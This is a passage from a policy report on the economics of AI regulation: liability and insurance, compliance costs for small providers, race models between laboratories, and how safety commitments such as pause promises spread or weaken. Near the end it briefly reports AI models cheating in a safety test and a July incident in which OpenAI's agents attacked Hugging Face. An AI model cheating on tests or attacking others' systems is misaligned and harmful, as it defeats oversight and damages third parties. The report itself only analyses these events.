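Insurance could help solve this problem by ensuring that money is available to pay claims, and it could reward careful providers with lower premiums. Suppose a careful provider has a 0.1% chance each year of facing a $100 million claim, and a careless one has a 1% chance. An insurer that could tell them apart would need to charge the careful provider about $100,000 a year and the careless one about $1 million. If it couldn't, it might charge both the average, $550,000, and the careful provider would subsidise the careless one.

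Some insurers have chosen to avoid the risk instead. In late 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from certain policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. A blanket exclusion gives providers no reason to be safer than their rivals, because it applies equally to businesses that use well-tested models and those that use poorly tested ones. But it may make these businesses choose models more carefully, since they would pay for any harm themselves.

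Insurance that depends on an inspection would do more to separate providers. Deutscher describes a standard for AI audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025 with help from several AI companies. AIUC also arranges insurance for AI agents that meet the standard. Insurers played a similar role in testing electrical goods, but they had learned about fires from thousands of burnt houses. They have no comparable record of AI disasters to base prices on.

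### Which providers liability doesn't reach

Liability does least to deter companies with few assets. Suppose a provider's model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and a $2 million safety measure would remove the danger. A provider with $10 billion in assets faces an expected loss of $10 million, so the measure is worth buying. A provider with $30 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $300,000, and it saves money by taking the risk. Strict liability could therefore widen the gap by making only the richer provider safer, unless the law also requires providers to carry insurance or hold enough money to pay for the harm.

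Courts can enforce liability against foreign providers that have local business to protect. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries above its search results, rejecting the defence that users could check the facts themselves. Google can't easily ignore a ruling in one of its largest European markets. A victim could win a similar case against a Chinese developer with no offices or bank accounts in Germany, but might never collect the money. The state laws on frontier models have the same problem. They apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but an attorney general still has to get a foreign company to pay. The EU's product directive partly solves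 this by letting victims sue the importer or the manufacturer's representative in Europe.

Open-weight developers are even harder to hold responsible. They keep no record of what people do with a downloaded model, and a user may have removed its safeguards before the harm occurred. A victim may therefore struggle to show that the developer was at fault, or even who made the model. The EU directive also exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Courts may have to decide whether this exemption covers a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services.

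Victims can more easily sue a downstream firm that builds a product on the open model. In Tsoy's model, it doesn't matter whether the firm or the provider is liable, because a liable firm passes the cost back by paying the provider a lower fee. But a firm that downloads a model for free has no fee to reduce, so it can't pass the cost back. It can only add its own safeguards or choose another model, and the developer loses no revenue either way. If a criminal runs the model on a private computer, the victim may have nobody to sue who could pay.

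## Do compliance costs drive out smaller providers?

Safety and transparency laws cost money to follow, and small providers that can't afford to comply may leave the market even if they are careful.

### Why a fixed cost weighs more on a small provider

A provider must study the law, document its models, set up incident reporting and perhaps pay an auditor, whether it has a thousand customers or a billion. If this work costs $2 million a year, that is 20% of revenue for a provider with $10 million in sales and 0.01% for one with $20 billion. If both would otherwise keep 15% of their revenue as profit, the small provider's $1.5 million profit becomes a $0.5 million loss, while the large provider's profit falls from $3 billion to $2.998 billion.

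A small provider has options other than closing. If European rules cost it $2 million and its European customers bring in only $1 million of profit, it can leave Europe and keep operating elsewhere. It can build on a larger provider's models instead of training its own, or stay below the size at which the law applies. It can also ignore the law and hope to avoid being caught, which leaves its customers with a product no safer than before.

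More founders say they are considering leaving than actually leave. ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts* reports a 2026 survey in which 58% of technology founders had delayed entering another EU market because of regulation, and 24% had moved their headquarters or were considering it. The survey covered all digital rules and was done in partnership with an industry association that campaigns for lighter ones. According to the European Commission's research centre, between 3.3% and 4.3% of venture-backed startups move their headquarters.

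Building on another company's model is common. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, give the example of Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which use their own data to adapt OpenAI's models for legal work. This takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch. A provider that switches to adapting another company's model survives, but the market has one fewer independent model. The provider may also be in a weaker position. In Qian and colleagues' economic model, cheaper computing raises the large provider's profit but can lower the profits of the firms that depend on that provider.

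### What the EU AI Act costs

Most estimates of compliance costs under the EU AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, which are AI products for sensitive uses such as hiring, education or infrastructure. Downstream firms build many of these products, so the estimates reflect those firms' costs more than the costs of general-purpose model providers.

Most later estimates start from figures in the European Commission's 2021 *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, produced by the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The study put the cost of certifying one AI system at €16,800 to €23,000. The lower figure is for a product that already needs a safety assessment for other reasons. Both figures assume that a company's own staff cost €32 an hour, which most of the experts who reviewed the draft thought too low for AI specialists.

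A quality management system, the set of procedures by which a company checks its own work, costs much more. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) estimates that a new one costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year in maintenance. An established manufacturer of medical devices probably has such a system already, but a startup often doesn't. According to the study, this initial cost could keep small companies out of the market.

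The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, used the same study to calculate that the Act would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. CEPS replied that the figure was grossly exaggerated. The Center appeared to have applied a compliance cost of 17% to all spending on AI, whereas CEPS expected only about 10% of systems to be high-risk. Correcting this alone would reduce the estimate to about €3 billion. The 17% was also calculated for a company that met none of the requirements beforehand, and most companies already do some of the work.

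The two sides also disagreed about whether to count the cost of quality management systems. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that the think tank's analyst, Ben Mueller, included it, while Commission staff left it out because most AI companies already had such a system. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (Haataja and Bryson, 2021) therefore warns against treating the Commission's assessment and the study behind it as one source. Leaving the cost out may be reasonable when estimating a total for the whole economy, but it hides the burden on companies without such a system, which would struggle most. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* similarly faults the 2021 study for calculating the total cost but not any disproportionate effect on small firms.

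More companies may face these costs than the Commission expected. It had estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. In 2026, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* used a language model and legal experts to classify German AI startups, and found that 142 of the 559 it could classify (25.4%) were high-risk. This figure is higher at least partly because the institute counted a startup as high-risk if any one of its products was, and the startups had about four products each. If each product had a 7% chance of being high-risk, independently of the others, about a quarter of the startups would have at least one high-risk product.

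For a company with 50 employees and one high-risk product, the institute cites a first-year cost of €216,000 to €319,000, also from the 2021 study. That could be a large part of a young company's budget, yet the institute found that high-risk startups had raised about as much money as the others. Investors may not have taken the cost into account yet, or may not expect it to matter.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) kept the original estimate of compliance costs, which was €100 million to €500 million a year for all high-risk providers, plus about €100 million for verification. It added that costs would be 34% higher if the law applied before technical standards were ready. The 34% comes from a survey where 40% of respondents gave no figure, and the calculation seems to count them as expecting no increase. Among those who gave a figure, the average expected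 increase was about 57%. In May 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone the high-risk duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into other products.

### What the rules for general-purpose models cost

The costs look much smaller for companies that train large models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with a strict draft of the Act, which would have required internal and external tests, technical documentation and a quality management system. The compliance cost in euros in the table is the sum of the paper's separate estimates for these requirements, which cover only work that companies weren't already doing.

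| Computing power used in training (operations) | Total investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The largest model requires 33 times the investment of the smallest but only 1.7 times the compliance spending. Relative to investment, compliance spending is therefore 19 times as high for the smaller developer, but it still equals little more than 1% of that developer's investment.

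The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, and some of its choices make the percentages look small. It counted the full price of the chips, although a developer can reuse them for its next model. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model with 10²⁵ operations costs tens of millions of euros. If training cost €50 million, compliance would add about 2%, nearly five times the share in the table. A small provider that funds training with investors' money but has hardly any revenue may still struggle to raise €1 million a year for compliance.

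Cost estimates for US frontier rules are rougher. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines a federal reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. The department expected compliance to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each if all 15 had to report. Industry groups called this far too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. The higher figure is about 8% of revenue for a company with $10 million in sales but less than 0.2% for one with $500 million, the level at which most duties in the state laws begin. The federal rule required only reports, however, so these estimates are of little use in predicting the cost of the yearly audit in Illinois.

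### What happened after Europe's privacy law

These estimates are predictions. The best evidence on how compliance costs affect small companies comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It applies to companies anywhere that handle EU residents' personal data.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (*Privacy & market concentration*, 2022) studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, appearing as a user in France, and recorded which suppliers each site used. One week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of suppliers had fallen by 15%. The market had become 17% more concentrated, because websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers. Google and Facebook gained the most in relative terms.

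The small suppliers in this study lost customers, which is different from being unable to pay for compliance. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites preferred large suppliers because their products were better or they seemed less legally risky. Similarly, a bank worried about liability might replace a small AI provider with a better-known competitor, even if the small provider complies fully.

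By the end of 2018, both changes had disappeared for the market as a whole. The law's effect may have been temporary, or websites may have stopped worrying when they saw little enforcement. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, and many websites used suppliers before asking visitors for consent. The effect lasted longer in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. Concentration there rose by 25.3% in the first week and was still 6.3% above its earlier level at the end of the year. This fits the enforcement explanation better, but the use of suppliers had been growing for years, so part of the recovery could have happened anyway.

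In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues found larger and more lasting effects. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as sharply, so the missing apps included some that people would have wanted. Using a model of demand, they estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they got from apps, not counting any value they placed on better privacy.

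The finding about disappearing apps is doubtful. Researchers pointed out in a reply published by the University of Oxford (2022) that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at the same time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day in March, almost two months before the law applied. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no similar drop.

The fall in new apps is better supported, because the number of new apps also roughly halved in Apple's store, which Google's clean-up can't explain. But the law affected apps almost everywhere, so Janßen and colleagues had no unaffected group for comparison, and interest in making apps may have been fading anyway. They also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. These answers suggest a real effect, though a smaller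 one than the store data suggest. The survey could also understate the effect, because it missed developers who had left the business.

### How far AI resembles apps

An app can be cheap to make, so even a modest legal cost may exceed what its developer expects to earn. A company that has spent €60 million on a model is unlikely to abandon it over €1 million of paperwork and testing. Besides adding costs, the GDPR restricted the use of personal data for advertising, which supplied over two-thirds of app revenue, while the laws on frontier models mostly require documents, tests and reports.

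Small downstream firms are more like app developers. A three-person company that sells a tool for sorting job applications has low costs, uncertain revenue and a product that the EU Act classifies as high-risk. If compliance costs reduce entry in AI, they will probably reduce it most among such firms. Fewer small applications would also mean fewer customers for small providers.

The OECD counted more than five times as many language-model developers in April 2026 as in January 2024, even though the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect during that period. The number might have grown more without those duties, but the increase doesn't suggest that they have closed the market to new developers.

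### What exemptions do

Legislators can exempt small companies by applying a rule only above a certain size, as California does with its thresholds for revenue and computing power. *SB 53 FAQs*, which explains an earlier version of the California law, put the cost of a training run of 10²⁶ operations in the high tens of millions of dollars, more than a new startup could afford.

A revenue threshold, such as California's $500 million, gives a company just below it a reason to stay there. If the duties cost $5 million a year and the company keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, it needs an extra $50 million in sales to pay for them. A company that expected its revenue to settle at $530 million would therefore earn more by stopping at $500 million. But the incentive affects only companies that expect to end up between $500 million and $550 million, so a provider that hopes to grow as large as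 Anthropic won't turn customers away to avoid the duties.

A threshold based on computing power is easier to avoid, because a developer can plan a training run that ends just below it. According to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, California's thresholds include the computing power used in later training and the revenue of affiliated companies. A developer therefore can't avoid the law by splitting the training into stages or moving the model to a small subsidiary.

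Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, is harder to deal with. The small model may have many of the large one's abilities but need far less computing power. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) reports that New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, covered some distilled models. But that version applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, so a small company that distilled a rival's model could still avoid it. In Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*, Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warns that thresholds of this kind can miss smaller models with real risks.

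Exemptions can therefore divide providers where the market hadn't. If two developers have equally capable models, but one has $600 million in revenue and the other has $400 million, only the first must publish a safety framework. The second may be just as careful, but nobody can require it to prove this, and someone planning a cyberattack can use either model. The exemption does little harm if small developers' models are also less capable, but it does more as capable models become cheaper to train. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, which could help.

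The EU prefers lighter duties to full exemption. In 2025, the Commission proposed extending some benefits for small companies to those with up to 750 employees and €150 million in turnover, according to Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda*. The German AI association KIBV (2026) supported this because companies that have just outgrown the old limit still struggle to comply and raise money. The Commission estimated a saving of only €2,000 per company on documentation, or €2.5 million a year in total. Eunews (2025) credited simpler documentation and similar measures with saving at least €225 million a year, but nearly all of that comes from dropping a duty to train staff in the use of AI.

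### How weaker pressure on safety can help newcomers

Small providers may also have an advantage, because a scandal at a famous company attracts more attention than one at an unknown company. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models how this affects competition. In the paper's model, each company trains a simple statistical model on a mixture of two kinds of data, one that improves performance and one that improves safety. The two goals conflict, so using more data for one worsens the result on the other.

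If α is the share of data that teaches performance, a company with unlimited data ends up with

- a performance loss of (1 − α)²L
- a safety loss of α²L

where L measures how strongly the two goals conflict, and lower losses are better. The established company suffers reputational damage if its safety loss exceeds a limit, τ. It therefore raises α until it reaches that limit, which leaves it with a performance loss of (√L − √τ)², as long as τ is no greater than L.

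In the simplest case, the newcomer has no such limit and trains only for performance, but it has less data. For illustration, suppose L is 1 and the newcomer's performance loss with n units of data is 1/√n.

| Limit on the established company's safety loss (τ) | Its performance loss | Data the newcomer needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (no real constraint) | 0 | Unlimited |
| 0.64 | 0.04 | 625 units |
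| 0.25 | 0.25 | 16 units |

The stricter the public is with the established company, the less data the newcomer needs to match it. With a limit of 0.25, the newcomer needs just 16 units of data to match an established company with unlimited data, but only if it neglects safety. If it faced the same limit, it would need as much data as the established company to perform as well.

In this model, the pressure that makes the leader safer also makes room for a less safe rival. A law that exempts small providers widens the difference in pressure between large and small providers, while a law that covers everyone narrows it but makes entry harder. Governments that want more competition and more safety may have to give up some of one to get the other.

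The result depends on a conflict between safety and performance, so it applies more to refusals than to reliability, which buyers want anyway. The model also assumes that newcomers escape attention, which isn't always true. For example, DeepSeek was much smaller than OpenAI when the US government published tests of weaknesses in DeepSeek's models.

### Do large laboratories want rules that hurt their rivals?

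Some critics suspect that large laboratories support regulation because it would hurt small competitors more. A large provider could profit from a rule even after paying to comply. Suppose a rule costs every provider $2 million a year and drives out ten providers with $10 million in annual revenue each. If a large provider picks up a fifth of their revenue, it gains $20 million in sales. At a profit margin of 15%, it earns an extra $3 million, which is more than the rule costs it.

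The usual reply is that the laws passed so far exempt those ten providers. With a $500 million threshold, they would pay little or nothing, and the large provider would bear the cost alone. Large companies have also often opposed state laws. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that AI companies pushed for federal legislation to block such laws, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark stressed the need to protect the public from a technology that is still poorly understood.

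The exemptions address only part of the criticism. A company can also gain from rules that require what it already does, because they cost it little and burden large rivals that do less. For example, Anthropic would find it easier than xAI to meet a rule on testing for dangerous abilities. Such a rule could still benefit the public, whatever the company's motive for supporting it. A threshold based on computing power can also start to affect smaller companies over time. If a training run costs $80 million today and computing prices halve every two years, the same run will cost $20 million in four years, and far more developers will reach the threshold. The revenue test would still protect most of them from the main duties.

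Size alone doesn't explain how three small companies, AI21 Labs, Writer and Mistral, behave. If small companies simply couldn't manage compliance work, they should also be the least transparent, but AI21 Labs and Writer did far better than Google and Amazon in the 2025 transparency index. Mistral did badly in the index but signed the whole European Code, so it evidently didn't consider the Code's duties unaffordable.

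But three companies are too few to settle the question. Writing a transparency report costs much less than testing a model for biological risks, so AI21 Labs and Writer might struggle with a law that required such tests. The index also leaves out any company that had closed or had decided never to train a model. To find out, researchers would have to follow small providers from before a law applies until well after regulators start to enforce it. The EU Act offers the first real chance to do this, because the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

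## Does the division last once competition intensifies?

The differences between providers could disappear if rivals copy the safest provider's practices, or if the safest provider lowers its standards to keep up with faster rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls the first a "race to the top" and warns that commercial incentives can also cause a "race to the bottom". Either race would make providers more alike, but the first would leave them much safer than the second.

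### A race that rewards speed

In theories of product quality, a provider can profit from differing from its rival. But in a race, most of the money goes to whoever finishes first, so a careful company that falls behind may earn very little. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models two companies racing to build a very valuable AI system. Each can take safety precautions or skip them. Skipping them saves time and money but may cause a disaster, in which the careless company loses everything it would have earned.

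Suppose the prize for finishing first is $100 billion and safe development takes ten years, so the prize is worth $10 billion per year of work. Precautions cost $1 billion a year. A company that skips them finishes in five years, so for that company the prize is worth $20 billion per year of work. Each company also earns $2 billion a year from its existing products.

If both companies are safe, each has an even chance of winning and expects $6 billion a year (5 + 2 − 1). A safe company with an unsafe rival loses the race and earns $1 billion (2 − 1). If the risk of disaster is 60%, an unsafe company with a safe rival has a 40% chance of earning $22 billion, or $8.8 billion on average. If both are unsafe, each has a 40% chance of avoiding disaster and expects $4.8 billion. The table shows one company's expected earnings, in billions of dollars a year, at four levels of risk.

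| Risk of disaster | Both safe | Safe, with an unsafe rival | Unsafe, with a safe rival | Both unsafe | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6 | 1 | 13.2 | 7.2 | Both unsafe |
| 60% | 6 | 1 | 8.8 | 4.8 | Both unsafe |
| 80% | 6 | 1 | 4.4 | 2.4 | Both safe or both unsafe |
| 95% | 6 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | Both safe |

An outcome is stable if neither company would gain by switching on its own. At a risk of 60%, either of two safe companies could raise its earnings from 6 to 8.8 by skipping its precautions. Both therefore skip them and earn 4.8 each, less than if both had stayed safe. At 80%, a company that abandoned its precautions while its rival kept them would drop from 6 to 4.4, and one that adopted them while its rival stayed unsafe would drop from 2.4 to 1. The outcome is therefore stable whether both companies start safe or both start unsafe.

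With these numbers, only the unsafe outcome is stable below a risk of about 73%, and only the safe one above about 92%. Between those levels, both are. (The paper's printed payoff table leaves out income from existing products and, apparently by mistake, the gain in speed when only one company is unsafe. The example includes both.)

Companies in the example tolerate enormous risks because they count only their own losses and ignore harm to everyone else. The model also assumes that a safe company gains nothing from a rival's disaster, not even the rival's customers. It is more useful for showing how rivalry changes a company's choice than for estimating how much risk real companies would accept.

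### Can one company stay safe in a race?

A division in which one company is safe and the other unsafe is not stable in any of the four cases in the table. Bova and colleagues note that such a division is possible for rare values, but their method never selects it. They assume that companies learn from one another which strategy earns more, and this leads both to the same choice.

Companies with more to lose can end up divided. Suppose a disaster also costs the careless company $100 billion in damages, or $20 billion for each year of its five-year project. Both companies now stay safe if the risk is above about 38%, and both are unsafe if it is below about 34%. Between those levels, only one stays safe. The unsafe company has no serious competition for the prize, so the possible damages are worth risking. Its rival stays safe because skipping precautions too would expose it to the same damages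 for only half the chance of winning.

A regulator can also make the safe outcome stable. At a risk of 60%, for example, it would need to catch unsafe companies about a third of the time and stop those it catches from earning anything. Bova and colleagues warn against paying private regulators only for the violations they catch, because companies behave better when they see a good regulator, which leaves it with little to catch and no income. They suggest paying regulators unless they miss unsafe conduct they should have found.

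### How a safety warning can speed up a rival

A company that warns the public about a dangerous capability also reveals something about its progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds proof of a danger and must decide whether to publish it. The warning helps others protect themselves, for instance by repairing vulnerable software. But a rival may infer from it that the laboratory is ahead, and speed up its own research.

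Suppose 60% of the laboratories that find such a danger are ahead, and the rival gains from speeding up only if there is at least a 50% chance that it faces a laboratory that is ahead. A warning is worth $2 million to the laboratory that issues it. If the rival speeds up, a laboratory that is ahead loses $2 million and any other laboratory loses $1 million. Preparing a warning costs between $0 and $10 million, with all amounts equally likely.

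If the rival always sped up after a warning, laboratories that were ahead would stay silent because they would gain nothing by warning. Warnings would then come only from the others, and the rival would have no reason to react. If the rival never reacted, both kinds of laboratory would be equally willing to warn, so 60% of warnings would come from those ahead and the rival would do better to speed up. The rival therefore speeds up after half of all warnings. Laboratories that are ahead report 10% of the dangers they find, and the others report 15%.

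In this model, paying laboratories to report dangers can also speed up the race. If the reward rises from $2 million to $3 million, laboratories report 18% of dangers instead of 12%, but the rival speeds up after 75% of warnings instead of 50%. The share of dangers that lead to a faster race therefore more than doubles, from 6% to 13.5%. Someone looking only at the warnings would see more of them, from the same mix of laboratories, and could miss this increase.

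Voluntary warnings still make an accident less likely if a laboratory issues them only to prevent an accident that would hurt it too. Such a laboratory would stay silent if it expected the rival's reaction to do more harm than the warning prevented. Ding finds that outside rewards can remove this safeguard, and that a confidential channel for some reports can make the rival less likely to react to each public report.

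Ding's main example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious weaknesses in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and used it to help organisations repair their systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI soon expanded its own programme, which gave selected users access to its models for cybersecurity. But that programme had existed since February, and Ding acknowledges that public records can't show whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic also published some of the model's test results, so rivals didn't have to infer its progress from the warning alone.

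If Ding is right, competition discourages transparency most among the laboratories furthest ahead. A leading provider that discloses little about a danger may be protecting its lead, which is a different problem from failing to test for it.

Ding's model lets the laboratory choose what its rival sees. In other race models, what competitors can observe is fixed in advance, and what they can't observe affects how much risk they take. Ding cites *The Simple Game Theory of AI Race* (Biais, Landier and Vives, 2026) as one of these. The earlier race example, without damages, shows why visibility could matter. At a risk of 75%, both outcomes are stable, and a company earns more by being safe only if it is at least 80% sure that its rival is safe too. A company that can't see what its rival is doing may therefore skip precautions even though both would prefer to be careful. Outside inspectors could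 prevent this by confirming that each company is taking the precautions it promised.

### How safety practices spread

Published safety frameworks are the best-known example of providers following a leader. Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising stricter safeguards if a model reached certain capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies later introduced filters like Anthropic's for content about biological weapons. California, New York and the EU then began requiring large developers to publish such frameworks.

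The timing supports Anthropic's account of its own influence, but the other companies faced the same governments and the same advances in AI, so they might have written frameworks anyway. A framework is also easier to copy than the work behind it. xAI has a framework but still scores badly for risk assessment.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how competition for staff can spread responsible practices. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of one, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", Amodei writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

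Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some job candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which could mislead other companies about the practice's importance. A larger objection is that Anthropic influences its rivals most when it is ahead, and staying ahead makes them develop AI faster. Amodei accepts this as "a real tension". Mowshowitz considers even the best company's practices "woefully inadequate", and so sees faster development as a serious drawback of spreading them this way.

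A recent promise by Anthropic spread to OpenAI within days. On September 12, 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they can check whether the company follows its own safety practices. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that the access remains voluntary and under the companies' control until they settle and publish the details.

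### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

Anthropic provides the best evidence that competitive pressure can weaken a leader's commitments. Until February 2026, it promised to stop training or releasing models if it couldn't make them acceptably safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that this promise applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

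The policy argues that a careful company could make the world less safe by pausing alone, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company would also lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. The safe company in the race example is in this position when it earns $1 billion while its rival takes the prize.

Anthropic now promises to delay a model only in certain competitive situations. These promises cover its most capable models.

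| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained catastrophic risk | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
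| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless. If four companies had equally capable models and three of them were careful, the careless fourth would release Anthropic from the duty to match the others. The promises work best if competitors can prove they are safe, which is another reason outside checks matter.

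Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had become dangerous enough to require the next set of safeguards. Governments had moved slowly and were prioritising growth and competitiveness. And a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. For example, Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND said that protection against the world's most capable hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

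Competition was part of the decision. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism. But Anthropic also wrote in the policy that the situation where a careful company loses out by pausing alone "has not yet arisen". Anthropic was therefore preparing for pressure it expected, and the revision isn't evidence that a rival had already forced it to release something unsafe.

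The old promise was also never as strong as it seemed to outsiders who took it as permanent. Karnofsky (2026) points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

Although Anthropic promised less about pausing, it promised to disclose more. It now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. It also has to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and grade its own progress on them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed one of these goals in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system that looks for ways around its safeguards against biological weapons.

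Later versions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April, Anthropic added that it might pause in other situations. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* said the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no promise requires it. The July version also required that at least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk reports, rather than everyone with ordinary clearance. Anthropic explained that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

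Reviewers for the 2026 Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. These are the four highest-ranked companies in the index, so on this one promise the leaders have moved closer to companies that never promised to pause. Their models may still be safer, because a company can weaken a promise about future dangers without removing the safeguards it already has.

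### Which companies rose and fell

The order of the companies also changes. Axios reports that Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the 2026 Safety Index, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Companies can therefore move into or out of the less safe group. But both moves happened below the top three, so they are weak evidence about whether a company can join or leave the leading group.

The new ranks may also exaggerate how much the companies changed. Companies that answer the institute's survey tend to score higher, and in 2026 Meta answered it but xAI didn't. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that hardly any companies were interested in taking part at first, but more than half did this time. Tegmark takes this as a sign that they care about the results. If he is right, the index itself also gives companies a reason to copy better-ranked rivals.

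OpenAI was one of two leading companies that delayed models in the autumn of 2026. It shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The decision evidently didn't take OpenAI out of the competition. In November it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test.

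On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model by six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that researchers would use the time to develop new protections, and that Amodei might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The pause applies to the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Six weeks is a substantial delay because developers tend to hold a place on the economic frontier for only a few months.

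Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Some investors may have thought that a delay would reduce the risk of an expensive accident. Others may have taken it as a sign that Anthropic had built something unusually powerful, which is how rivals interpret safety warnings in Ding's model. We can't tell which explanation is right from a single rise in the share price.

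Over the longer term, investors probably push companies to move faster. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, which the laboratories will have to recover from customers. OpenAI and Anthropic responded differently to this pressure. Altman said in September that OpenAI wouldn't list its shares in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company, while Anthropic went ahead with its listing.

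The two delays look like the opposite of a race to the bottom, and they came from the companies with the highest safety scores. It is unclear whether one company copied the other, because both delays followed the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and both companies were under pressure from politicians and their own employees.

### What employees can do

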